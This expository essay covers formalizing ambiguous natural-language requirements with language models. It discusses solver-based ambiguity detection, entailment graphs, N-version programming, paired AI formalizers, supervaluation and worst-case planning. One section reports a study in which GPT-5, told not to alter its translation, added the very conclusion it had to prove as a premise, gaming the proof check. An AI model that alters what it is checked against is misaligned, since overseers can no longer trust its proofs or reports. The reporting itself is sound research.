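Convergence shows only that the model now formalizes the new sentence the same way five times. The loop never compares that sentence with what the author meant, and any clear sentence would end it, including one with the wrong content. For the air limits, the rewrite assigns 200 to the lower range. That is the more cautious choice, but nothing in the original wording supports it over the alternative. Other rewrites changed more:

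| Original | Rewrite | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pump doses anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume" | at exactly the set rate | dosing by set volume is no longer an option |
| Blood pump "cannot be started anymore" once the dialyzer is empty | cannot be started or kept running | a running pump has to stop |
| Both blood-line connectors are connected to the patient "simultaneously" | one is connected if and only if the other is | both may be disconnected |
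| Temperature "parameter" must be within 33 to 40°C | temperature "setting" must be within 33 to 40°C inclusive | may cover only the value the operator enters |

The last three rewrites may be what the author wanted. The first is hard to defend, since the original mentions a set volume. Hall and Eiers show the final text to the user for review and acknowledge that they do not directly measure fidelity. But a user who sees a clear sentence may not notice that the rewrite chose one reading. It would be safer to ask the author about the witness before rewriting anything. *ClarifySTL* (2026) describes a tool that asks the user questions. It relies on a language model to find the differences by comparing English descriptions of the formulas, so it may miss some that a solver would find.

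Nor does the figure of 12 count the ambiguous requirements, since some of the differences may be the model's mistakes. (The paper also lists 14 distinct encodings for the anticoagulant requirement, which is more than five formulas can provide unless the count treats parts of a formula separately.)

Simply asking a language model whether a requirement is ambiguous works poorly. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) tested models on clear programming tasks and ambiguous versions of them. The models called most of all the tasks ambiguous, and only about half of the tasks they flagged were, roughly the same share as if they had flagged every task. A solver's report can also be a false alarm, but it includes a concrete case that the author can judge.

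### Ordering the readings by strength

Once an engineer knows that the readings differ, someone still has to choose a formula. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, a paper from Amazon Web Services, propose arranging the candidates in an "entailment graph", which orders them from stronger to weaker. Their main example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." It has five candidate formalizations:

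- Certificate and token: every request uses a certificate that proves the sender's identity and carries a signed token that authorizes payments.
- Certificate and address: every request uses a certificate and comes from an approved network address.
- Certificate: every request uses a certificate.
- Any credential: every request carries a certificate, a token or a key.
- Any credential on arrival: every request that actually reaches the service carries one of these.

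The method has four steps:

1. A solver orders the candidates. "Certificate and token" and "certificate and address" are the strongest and are incomparable. Both imply "certificate", which implies "any credential", which implies "any credential on arrival".
2. A search starts from the strongest candidates and moves down. Before moving from a candidate u to a weaker one v, it asks whether the additional situations that v allows, v ∧ ¬u, still satisfy the rule. It stops at the weakest candidates that guarantee the rule, called the sufficient frontier.
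3. Another search starts from the weakest candidate and moves up. Before moving from v to a stronger candidate u, it asks whether the rule guarantees what u adds, v ⇒ u. It stops at the strongest candidates that the rule guarantees, called the necessary frontier.
4. The software computes N ∧ ¬S ∧ C, where N requires everything on the necessary frontier, S requires at least one candidate on the sufficient frontier, and C is the context. This formula describes the situations that remain ambiguous.

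The solver cannot answer the questions in steps 2 and 3 because the rule is still in English, so a language model answers them using a description of the context.

Suppose the service runs on a trusted internal network with no special regulations. The downward search drops the token, the approved address and the certificate as unnecessary and reaches "any credential". It stops there because "any credential on arrival" would allow a service that checks nothing but has not yet received a request. The upward search cannot move past "any credential on arrival", since "all requests" might mean only those that arrive. The remaining formula is "any credential on arrival" and not "any credential". It describes, for example, a new service that has no checks and is not yet connected to the network. The engineer can now ask the rule's author whether such a service complies.

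The same graph gives other results in other contexts:

| Context | Sufficient frontier | Necessary frontier | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments on an open network | certificate and token | certificate and token | nothing |
| Trusted internal network | any credential | any credential on arrival | a service with no checks and no traffic |
| Two independent layers required | certificate and token; certificate and address | certificate | a certificate with some other second layer |

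The last row shows how much the graph depends on the language model's answers. One answer was that two layers must include a certificate. The graph therefore treats a token plus an approved address as a violation, although these are also two layers and the context as described does not rule them out.

Acar and Goldweber prove that if the model never accepts a false step, every candidate on the sufficient frontier is safe to enforce, meaning it allows nothing the rule forbids. If the model wrongly rejects a step, the chosen formula can only become stricter than necessary. They checked the proofs in Lean, but no proof can show that the model's answers about an English sentence are right.

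### Tests on cloud rules

The researchers applied the method to 64 safety rules for Amazon's cloud. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten formulas for each rule and answered the questions in the searches. For 44 rules, all the formulas were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert deployed compliant and non-compliant configurations to see what Amazon's systems accept, then judged the formula each method selected. A selection is unsafe if it allows a violation.

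| Method | Matches expert | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Self-consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| One question per formula | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Majority vote, which picks the most common formula after grouping equivalent ones, was unsafe in 25% of cases. Self-consistency, in which a language model sees all the candidates and picks the one most consistent with the others, was unsafe in 10%. In "one question per formula", the same model used for the entailment graph judges whether each whole formula guarantees the rule. This method did poorly, which suggests that the model judges small differences between formulas more reliably than whole formulas.

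Majority vote can choose the wrong formula, as it did for a rule requiring all methods in a web service to have logging enabled. Four of the ten formulas required logging on any methods present, and three required at least one method and logging on all of them. Majority vote chose the weaker formula, which accepts a service with no methods, but on Amazon's cloud, having no logging configured is a violation. The entailment graph chose the stronger formula and identified "no methods" as the ambiguous case.

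Zero unsafe selections out of 20 is encouraging but not conclusive. If the method made unsafe selections 14% of the time, it would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 20 cases. Safety alone is also easy to achieve, because a formula that rejects every configuration never allows a violation. The 18 matches with the expert are therefore important evidence that the method does more than choose strict formulas.

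Acar and Goldweber then ran a larger study that added altered versions of the 64 rules, and 152 of the resulting statements had formulas that disagreed. No expert judged these. Instead, a language model flagged suspicious selections by the entailment graph, and the researchers inspected each flagged case. They found three in which the search had wrongly accepted a weaker formula:

- Two concerned a setting that must be "ENABLED" for data to be encrypted in transit. The selected formulas also accepted "enabled", which does not turn encryption on.
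- One concerned a requirement for code written directly into a configuration file, followed by "(Node.js and Python only)". The model took the parenthesis to mean that the requirement did not apply to other languages. The formula therefore accepted Java code, which Amazon's system does not allow there.

The researchers call the second reading of the parenthesis "textually defensible". The wording allows it, but the way Amazon's system works rules it out. They expect that giving the model the platform's technical constraints would prevent all three errors, but have not tested this.

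In ten more cases, none of the candidate formulas guaranteed the rule. The method should have reported this, but the software treats the strongest candidates as sufficient and selected one that was too weak. If those ten cases count as declined, the method was safe in at most 149 of 152 cases (98.0%). If they are judged by the formulas it returned, it was safe in at most 139 (91.4%). Both figures are upper limits because nobody inspected the selections that the language model did not flag, and that model had also made the original decisions.

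### The same rule in other words

Giving a model the same sentence five times tests only one wording. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that has small language models translate requirements into linear temporal logic and checks whether the resulting formulas can all hold together. Its experiments include several wordings of "requests will not be granted". The tool translated "requests are not granted" into a formula meaning that no grant ever occurs, but it translated "no request shall be granted" into one meaning that nobody ever makes a request. A system that receives requests and refuses them all satisfies the first formula and violates the second.

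The second formula is a mistake, so rewording a sentence can reveal a translator's error as well as an ambiguity. The experiment used only a few sentences and a model with 14 billion parameters, but larger models are sensitive to wording too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tested the translation of mathematical statements and their proofs. On one set of problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of fully correct translations ranged from 17.2% to 22.5%, depending on the style of the English text.

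Examples in the prompt can also determine which reading the model uses. In "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", the condition can mean that at least one of a and b is false, or that both are. The model used the first reading when the tool retrieved a similar sentence with that reading from its library, and the second without that example. Five samples that share such an example may agree only because they all copy its reading.

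Andresel and colleagues also show how a benchmark can count a second reading as an error. Without examples that overlapped with the test, their tool matched the expert's formula on 18 of 36 difficult sentences. Accepting plausible alternatives raised the number to 23, so five of the 18 apparent errors were defensible readings.

### Valid proofs from wrong translations

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether a bad translation becomes apparent when a model tries to prove something from it. For each of 303 logic problems in English, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to translate the premises and conclusion into Lean and then prove or disprove the conclusion.

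When a model translated and proved in one pass, the researchers found no sign that it systematically distorted the translation to get a proof. It usually reported that it could not find one. They then separated the two steps and told the models not to change the translation while proving. GPT-5 still added premises in 107 of 909 runs, and in most of these it added the conclusion it was supposed to prove. Comparing the text before and after the proof step reveals such additions. DeepSeek-R1 rarely added anything, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise at the start, which this comparison cannot detect.

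In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs another premise linking Tokyo to those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the first premise as if it already mentioned the last Olympics, so the premise and the conclusion became the same formula and the proof was valid but trivial.

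A solver could not easily compare two such translations, because each uses its own terms. VERIMED makes the formulas comparable by giving the language model a fixed list of 85 variables, but the list excludes some readings.

### Readings that no sample produces

All these methods compare formulas that a person or program has already written, so the solver cannot find a witness for any reading missing from the samples.

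Suppose a requirement has two readings, and a model gives one of them 90% of the time. The probability that five samples include both readings is only 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> − 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41%. With 20 samples, it is 88%. If the rarer reading appears in 1% of samples, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

More samples do not reveal a reading that the model never uses. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a program that must remove repeated connections, which can mean deleting every copy or keeping the first. All 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote kept the first, although an example in the task description showed that every copy should be deleted. Comparing the programs would have found no ambiguity.

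Newer models also miss some intended readings, even with several attempts. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, had models write five formulas for each of 96 descriptions of what a piece of Java code should do. GPT-5.5's first formula was the intended one in 85 cases, and its other four included the intended one in only 3 of the remaining 11. Claude Opus 4.8's first formula was the intended one in 87 cases, and its other four included it in only 2 of the remaining 9. Some of the remaining misses may be due to the descriptions, which another language model wrote from the intended formulas and which may leave out details.

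A developer can ask for different readings, but *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) reports that language models then typically list only some of them, usually the most straightforward. Asking can also produce too much variety. In Amazon's first study, separate samples disagreed for 31% of the rules. In the larger study, the researchers asked for ten distinct formulas in a single prompt, and the formulas disagreed for 86% of the rules. That study also left out the background information and included altered rules, so the prompt may not explain the whole increase. Still, the share of requirements that such a test flags depends on how the engineers collect the formulas, as well as on how ambiguous the requirements are.

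Acar and Goldweber got a wider range of readings of the payment rule by describing different kinds of network and asking for strong and weak formulas for each. This produced a reading that combined an approved address with a credential, which none of their original five candidates did. The method works if the engineer already knows which circumstances might matter.

The logic can also exclude readings. VERIMED's formulas describe the machine at a single moment, so they can only approximate a requirement that the blood pump stop "after 400 mL have been reinfused". Engineers might disagree about whether the pump may take a second to stop. The formulas cannot express that delay, so drawing more samples would not reveal the disagreement.

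## What does agreement between independent formalizations prove?

Formulas for the same sentence aren't necessarily right just because a solver finds no difference between them. Their writers may all have made the same mistake, or all have picked the same one of two equally faithful readings. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make software more reliable by writing each program several times.

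### Twenty-seven programs

In N-version programming, several teams write programs for the same specification without consulting each other. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from the corresponding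 result of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. With the failure rates they measured, independence predicts that two or more programs would fail together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

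where n is the number of inputs, K is the number on which two or more programs failed, and P is the probability of such a joint failure under independence. A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence with 99% confidence, and z was 100.51.

Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, roughly 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been more than 600 times lower than for single programs.

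About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one programmer forgot, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as 0. Programs with seemingly unrelated faults also failed on the same inputs.

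Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults came from an ambiguous specification, since they had corrected the text after an earlier project used it. Tockey (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, disagrees, citing the follow-up study by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, to argue that many shared faults concerned boundary cases that the specification did not cover. The two faults described above support Knight and Leveson's view, because geometry determines whether three points lie on a line.

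### The dispute over the experiment

Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA, blamed the result on how the students had worked. They objected that the programs were small classroom exercises, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that nobody had imposed a strict development process.

Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The critics said a newer UCLA study reached a different result, but that study counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which gave the programmers less room to differ.

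Their best evidence was a NASA replication with 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected independence, according to the reply. Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, both worked on its paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). The replication makes it hard to blame the original result on one group's methods, although it does not show how strongly failures are correlated in other programs. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

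N-version programming was long limited mostly to safety-critical systems because writing every program several times was expensive. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the method again. Tockey sees no reason to expect these versions to share fewer faults, since the models learned from code that contains the same faults.

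### Two AI formalizers

The Formal Context Protocol (FCP), which Shashank introduced in November 2026, applies the idea to formalizations. Two language models separately write a formula for every requirement without seeing the design or program to be checked. Software then searches for a behaviour that one formula allows and the other forbids. If it finds one, the requirement's author has to decide whether that behaviour should be allowed. FCP certifies a requirement only if the design satisfies it, the two formulas agree, and several further checks find no problem.

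All the language models in the study were versions of Claude. The study counted errors using a "gold" reading of each requirement, which represents what the author meant.

The first part of the study covered four hardware designs: a queue, an arbiter that decides whose turn it is, and two components that pass on commands. Of 98 AI-written formalizations, 44 matched the gold reading. The others differed in timing, conditions, or how they resolved contradictions in the specification. Faulty versions of the designs violated requirements in 244 cases. Accepting each formalizer's formulas as written certified 56 of these violations as correct behaviour, while FCP certified none.

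In one case, the specification required users not to add items to a full queue. One formalizer encoded this rule as an assumption about the environment, so its formulas no longer tested what the queue does when a user adds an item anyway. Two of the formulas held only because the situation they describe could never arise. Comparing them with the other formalizer's formulas exposed the problem.

The two formalizers disagreed about 45 requirements, and every disagreement involved a real error. They agreed about 11 and were right about nine of them. In the other two, both had misread an ambiguous sentence about taking turns in the arbiter.

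The perfect score for disagreements follows from how the study defines an error. Two different formulas cannot both match a single gold reading, so at least one must be wrong. The definition does not guarantee the result for agreements, but 11 cases are too few to estimate an error rate with any precision.

A simple model shows why agreement is evidence. Suppose each formalizer is right 45% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over ten possible misreadings. Two independent formalizers then both choose the right reading in 0.45² ≈ 20% of cases and the same wrong one in 0.55²/10 ≈ 3%, so when they agree they are right 87% of the time. If one tempting misreading accounts for half of all errors, this falls to 71%, because the formalizers make the same error more often even though each is still right 45% of the time.

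### Comparing formulas in context

Two formulas may differ only in situations that another requirement forbids. Suppose one rule requires a robot to slow down near people, and another forbids it to reverse. One formalizer applies the first rule only to forward motion, and the other applies it to motion in either direction. Their formulas differ for a robot that reverses quickly towards someone, but they are equivalent for all behaviours that satisfy the second rule.

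This is safe only if the robot really never reverses. FCP therefore compares the two formulas on behaviours that satisfy every other requirement under both formalizers' readings, and it requires a proof that the design also satisfies all of those readings. The table compares this rule with others, and its second column counts the readings each rule accepted on the correct designs.

| Rule for accepting a reading | Accepted, out of 104 | Violations certified, out of 244 |
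|---|---|---|
| The design satisfies the formalizer's own formula | 92 | 56 |
| The design satisfies all formalizers' formulas, with no comparison | 77 | 10 |
| The formulas agree given the fewest other requirements needed, and the design satisfies those | 64 | 5 |
| The formulas agree given all other requirements, and the design satisfies those | 31 | 0 |
| The formulas agree without any context | 7 | 0 |

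Using the full context raised acceptance from 7 to 31 without certifying a violation. But the whole gain came from one of the four designs, the only one that satisfied every requirement under both formalizers' readings. On the other designs, most differences between formulas also disappeared in context, but the missing proofs still blocked acceptance. So if a formalizer badly misreads one requirement, a person may have to review all the others.

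The rule that used as little context as possible accepted twice as many readings. It certified five violations, and both formalizers were wrong in four of them.

### A gift card that every model read the same way

In the second part of the study, three models each wrote a program and its tests for ten tasks. Every task contained a planted contradiction, so no program could satisfy all the rules. Each program still passed the tests its own model wrote. Relying on those tests would have certified all 33 violations, while FCP certified three.

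In nine of the ten tasks, all three models resolved the contradiction the same way. One task required them to show the last four digits of a card number but never more than a quarter of its digits. A quarter of a 12-digit number is three digits, and all three programs showed three. Someone who compared only the programs would have had no sign that the instructions conflicted.

FCP's three errors all came from a gift-card task. Loading $100 or more earns a $5 bonus, the balance may not exceed $500, and the program must refuse "a load that would take it over" this limit. Suppose someone loads $495.01 onto an empty card.

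| Reading | Amount compared with the limit | What the program must do |
|---|---|---|
| The load alone counts | $495.01 | accept it, after which the bonus breaks the limit |
| The load and the bonus count | $500.01 | refuse it |

Both formalizers and all three programs used the second reading, under which the rules no longer conflict. FCP proved that, under this reading, the programs satisfied the rules for any sequence of transactions. The first reading is the gold one, so the study counts the result as three false certificates.

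An earlier step had detected the ambiguity in the phrase but flagged it only on the rule about the limit. The phrase's meaning also determines which loads the program must accept, and that rule had no flag. Shashank then added another formalizer, instructed to use the reading that none of the others had chosen. Any rule for which this made a difference went to the author. Across the ten tasks, the change removed the three false certificates but also withheld 12 of 87 correct ones. It still needs a test on new tasks, because Shashank introduced it after seeing the failure. It also works only for ambiguities that some model has detected.

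It is debatable whether the models were wrong. Their reading lets all the rules hold at once, which is normally what an author wants. The literal reading counts as correct only because the study chose it as the gold standard.

Another agreement is harder to defend. For a program meant to save files safely, both formalizers accepted a version that tells the computer to write a file to disk while some of the text is still in the program's memory. A power cut could then destroy that text. An example in the instructions supports this reading, but the purpose of the rule excludes it.

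### An email of six or seven sentences

The study also includes a task where neither reading is clearly mistaken. The instructions for a product-launch email ask for a greeting, three sentences about features, each followed by a sentence about a benefit, and a body of fewer than seven sentences. If the greeting counts as part of the body, the total is seven, and no email can follow the instructions. If it doesn't, the total is six and the task is possible.

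Three models each wrote an email, and one of them, Claude Opus, also checked all three emails against an 11-item list. It marked all 33 items as passed and judged that the instructions could be met, because it did not count the greeting. Shashank calls this reading defensible but points out that the assessment never mentioned the alternative, which is to count the greeting, and that every email then fails. FCP found the conflict in 12 seconds and turned it into a question for the author.

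People rarely give instructions they know to be impossible, which is one argument for the six-sentence reading. But they do give them by accident, and assuming that a text is consistent would hide those accidents.

The choice of reading can also change what counts as a guarantee. One task, about an online shop's returns assistant, left it unclear whether the software only had to block refunds over $150 or also had to pass the customer to a person. Under the first reading, the software enforces the rule whatever the AI model proposes, while the second also depends on the model behaving correctly.

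The study can count agreements as right or wrong only if there is one intended reading, and equally faithful formalizations don't have one. If the author never considered whether the greeting counts, two formalizers who disagree about it may both have done their work properly. If they agree, we learn only which reading they prefer. They can agree often even though neither reading is better, just as repeated samples from one model often miss a reading it rarely uses.

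If nearly all competent readers among the people who wrote a requirement or have to follow it understand it in the same way, that is a good argument that their reading is what it means. The argument is much weaker when the readers are several copies of one language model, because their shared preference may come from their training data and not from the requirement's wording or context.

### Four models with the same bias

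One might expect models from different companies to make different mistakes. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested four models from three companies: Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Each had to say whether a condition could be settled by a fixed check or required judgement. For example, a fixed check can settle whether a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure is "adequate" requires judgement. The models did not write formulas, but anyone who formalizes a rule has to answer this question first.

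| Source of the conditions | Conditions | All four said "checkable" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and US financial guidance | 231 | 33 | 97% |
| Rules for an AI agent that handles credit | 73 | 41 | 83% |

On the legal texts, the models were biased in different directions, and GPT-4o was so cautious that it called only 41 conditions checkable, so a condition that all four called checkable was usually a clear case. On the agent's rules, all four tended to call too much checkable, and 7 of their 41 unanimous answers were wrong. Calling every one of these rules checkable would have been right 67% of the time, so the unanimous answers were only 16 percentage points more accurate.

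One of the agent's rules forbids it from recording a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. The agent itself fills in the database field named in the rule, so checking that field would confirm only what the agent had written.

Adding a fifth model did not help, because it was more permissive than the other four and accepted everything they had all accepted, including the seven mistakes.

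Rhodes also gave the four models more detailed instructions with worked examples. On 71 conditions from the legal texts, the models had disagreed before and now agreed unanimously, but their shared answer was right only 58% of the time. Where they had agreed without the extra instructions, they were right 89% of the time. The 71 conditions were harder, and a majority vote had previously been right on 49% of them, so the instructions improved accuracy, but they improved agreement far more. With a different set of worked examples, also correct, the newly unanimous answers were right 76% of the time.

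These percentages are rough because an AI model supplied the correct answers for the legal texts, the agent's rules all come from one system, and the four models are no longer new. Still, the seven shared mistakes show that using models from several companies does not guarantee independent errors.

### Can several false models support a true result?

Philosophers of science have a similar debate about robustness analysis, which tests whether different models lead to the same result, much as different formalizations may give the same verdict. FCP's formalizers agree in a different sense, by writing equivalent formulas.

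In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins argued that all models of nature are partly false, but that a result is more reliable if several different models lead to it. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft, 2010) quotes the best-known summary of this argument: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, illustrates the method with a model of x prey and y predators:

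- dx/dt = αx − βxy
- dy/dt = −γy + δxy

Without the other species, the prey multiply at rate α and the predators die off at rate γ. The other two terms describe predators eating prey. The populations are in balance when the number of prey is x = γ/δ and the number of predators is y = α/β. A poison that kills both species at rate p lowers α to α − p and raises γ to γ + p. The new balance is x = (γ + p)/δ and y = (α − p)/β, so there are more prey and fewer predators. The model assumes that prey cannot hide. Modellers later gave the prey hiding places and got the same result, so it does not depend on that assumption.

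The philosopher Michael Weisberg takes such findings to support the conditional statement that if predators gain from prey and prey lose to predators, then a general poison favours the prey, other things being equal. Determining whether a real population meets that condition requires separate observations.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized the method in 1993, concluding that robustness "lacks proper definition", as Bycroft reports. They also argued that observations don't support a result more strongly just because several models imply it. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins repeated that an inference is more reliable when several models jointly support it, and added that this had seemed too obvious to need an argument.

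Lehtinen reports that McLoone, Orzack and Sober restated the objection in 2025, arguing that a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from a proof that a result follows from a model, because this is a truth of logic that the reasoner would already know. Lehtinen answers that real modellers are not perfect reasoners, and that when they find a result survives without a doubtful assumption, they have good reason to rely more on the assumptions that remain. Lehtinen agrees that such a finding is not in itself empirical evidence.

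Both points apply to the corridor robot. The formulas that measured distance to the torso gave the verdict "safe" whether they covered only recorded instants or every instant, so the verdict did not depend on sampling. But adding more such formulas could not have revealed the problem with the elbow, because they would all share the choice to measure to the torso.

Levins's models are all false to some degree, but a set of formalizations may include one that states exactly what the author meant. If it does, and the descriptions of the system and its surroundings are accurate, a verdict that holds under every formalization in the set is correct, even if the people or AI models that wrote them share every bias. Shared biases matter because they make the set more likely to omit the intended reading.

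## Can safety be required under every admissible model?

A regulator could require a system to be safe under every admissible model instead of asking engineers to pick one. A verdict that is the same under all of them does not depend on which one the author meant.

### The demand

Let A be a stated set of admissible models. A system is safe over A if it is safe under every model in A, and unsafe over A if it is unsafe under every model in A. If the models disagree, it is neither.

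Adding models to the set can only shrink the range of systems that pass. Suppose set B contains every model in set A and some others. Any system that is safe over B is also safe over A, but a system that is safe over A may fail one of the added models. For example, the corridor robot passes if A contains only "torso, continuous", but fails if B adds "nearest part, continuous".

If safety is required under every admissible model, adding a formalization weaker than one already in the set does not change the verdict, provided both use the same descriptions of the system and its surroundings. Adding many weaker formalizations can therefore change the result of a majority vote, but not the verdict under this requirement.

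### Truth under every reading

*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) applies the same idea to vague sentences. Suppose Herbert has so little hair that it is unclear whether he is bald. Fine considers every admissible way of giving "bald" an exact boundary. "Herbert is bald" is true if it is true under all of them, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. Philosophers call this approach supervaluation. Fine treats ambiguous sentences in the same way, so "John went to the bank" is true only if John went to both the money bank and the river bank.

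Fine's main argument is that whether a compound sentence is true, false or indefinite depends on more than the status of its parts. Suppose a blob is on the border between pink and red, and is also a borderline case of "small". Then "the blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are all indefinite. But "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of drawing the boundary between pink and red makes the blob both, while "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite.

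Suppose a hospital requires its robot to report every pass closer than a metre to the safety officer, and every other pass to the corridor manager. The robot passes someone at 0.95 m from the elbow and 1.10 m from the torso, and reports nothing. It broke the first half of the rule if distance means distance to the nearest part of the body, and the second half if it means distance to the torso. The verdict on each half depends on how distance is modelled, but the robot violated the whole rule either way. An engineer therefore has to check the whole requirement within each model before comparing verdicts.

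Supervaluation also has an odd consequence for claims that something exists. Wherever we draw the boundary of "bald", there is a largest number of hairs a bald man can have, so "there is such a number" is true even though the number depends on the boundary. Likewise, "some design complies with the rule" can be true under every reading even though no single design complies under all of them. A regulator who demands safety under every model needs one design that is safe under all of them, so it isn't enough for each model to have some safe design.

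Supervaluation has rivals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Vagueness* notes that in 2020 Fine challenged the possibility of a borderline case. A regulator can require safety under every admissible model without settling that debate, because the requirement is a rule for approving systems, not a theory of truth.

### Planning for the worst model

Planners have a similar method for uncertainty about a system's surroundings. A Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the actions available in each, the reward for each action, and the probabilities of what happens next. Engineers often don't know those probabilities exactly. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, survey methods that replace the single set of probabilities with a collection of candidates and plan for the worst one:

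V(s) = max<sub>a</sub> { R(s, a) + inf<sub>P</sub> Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s, a, s′) · V(s′) }

Here V(s) is the value the system is guaranteed from state s, and R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a. P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to state s′, and "inf" selects the candidate P that gives the lowest value. A program starts with rough values and repeats the calculation until they settle. If the only reward is 1 point for arriving without touching anyone, V(s) is the guaranteed minimum probability of arriving safely.

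Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes, and there are two admissible models of how visitors behave.

| Route | Risk of contact if visitors are attentive | Risk if visitors are distracted | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 1% | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| Back corridor | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5.5% |

The guaranteed probability of a safe arrival is 0.91 through the lobby and 0.94 through the back corridor, so the formula selects the back corridor. A planner who gave both models equal weight would choose the lobby.

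The formula can be stricter than the regulator's requirement because it uses the worst candidate model for each step separately. Suppose a robot crosses a lobby twice. Under one model, the first crossing has a 1% risk and the second has none. Under the other, the risks are reversed. The total risk is 1% under each model, but the formula combines the two 1% risks and gives almost 2%. If the limit is 1.5%, the robot is safe under both models but fails the calculation.

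Suilen and colleagues also describe a version in which one model, chosen from a finite list, applies from start to finish. This fits the demand better but is harder to solve. The best plan may have to use what the robot has observed so far, and may also need random choices. Even evaluating a given plan is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method for it is known.

### The case for the demand

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the argument for such caution with a committee. The members' theories about the world all fit the available data equally well, and one theory is correct, but nobody knows which. A majority vote goes wrong whenever the member with the correct theory is outvoted. But the highest probability of harm that any member predicts can never be lower than the true probability.

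Requiring safety under every admissible model also prevents a manufacturer from citing whichever model suits it, as Regulation 157 allows when its two driver models give different results. When a system fails this requirement, the models that give different results provide a concrete case that shows engineers what to change.

### Useful systems may fail

Bengio and colleagues measured how much caution reduces payouts on a simulated ten-armed slot machine. Each arm's average payout depends on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 theories about the machine. The machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a threshold. The most lucrative arms are therefore also the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

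A "guardrail" program blocks an arm if any plausible theory gives it too high a probability of an explosion. A theory counts as plausible if its probability, given the payouts so far, is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones, where α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 1, only the most probable theory qualifies, and if α is close to 0, nearly all of them do.

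In 10,000 games per setting, the guardrail blocked almost every arm when α was close to 0, so explosions were rare but reward was low. When α was close to 1, it rarely blocked any, and explosions were frequent.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never underestimates the true risk, provided α is smaller than δ times the initial probability of the true theory. With 1,024 equally probable theories and δ = 5%, α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. So the proof applies only when α is near the low end of its range, where the guardrail allows almost nothing. At higher values of α, the guardrail underestimated the risk less often than the proof allows, mainly because it overestimated the risk of fairly safe arms. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of dangerous arms.

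Leaving implausible models out of the set makes the requirement less restrictive, but this doesn't always help. In the experiment with images of clothing, no image satisfied every robustness formula, although each formula was admissible for some use.

### There may be nothing that passes

Some requirements have readings that no realistic system can satisfy together. The best-known case is about fairness instead of safety. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Each side had formalized "treats both groups equally" in its own way:

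- Error rate balance: the false-positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk) and the miss rate (the share of reoffenders not rated high-risk) are the same in both groups.
- Predictive parity: the precision (the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend) is the same in both groups.

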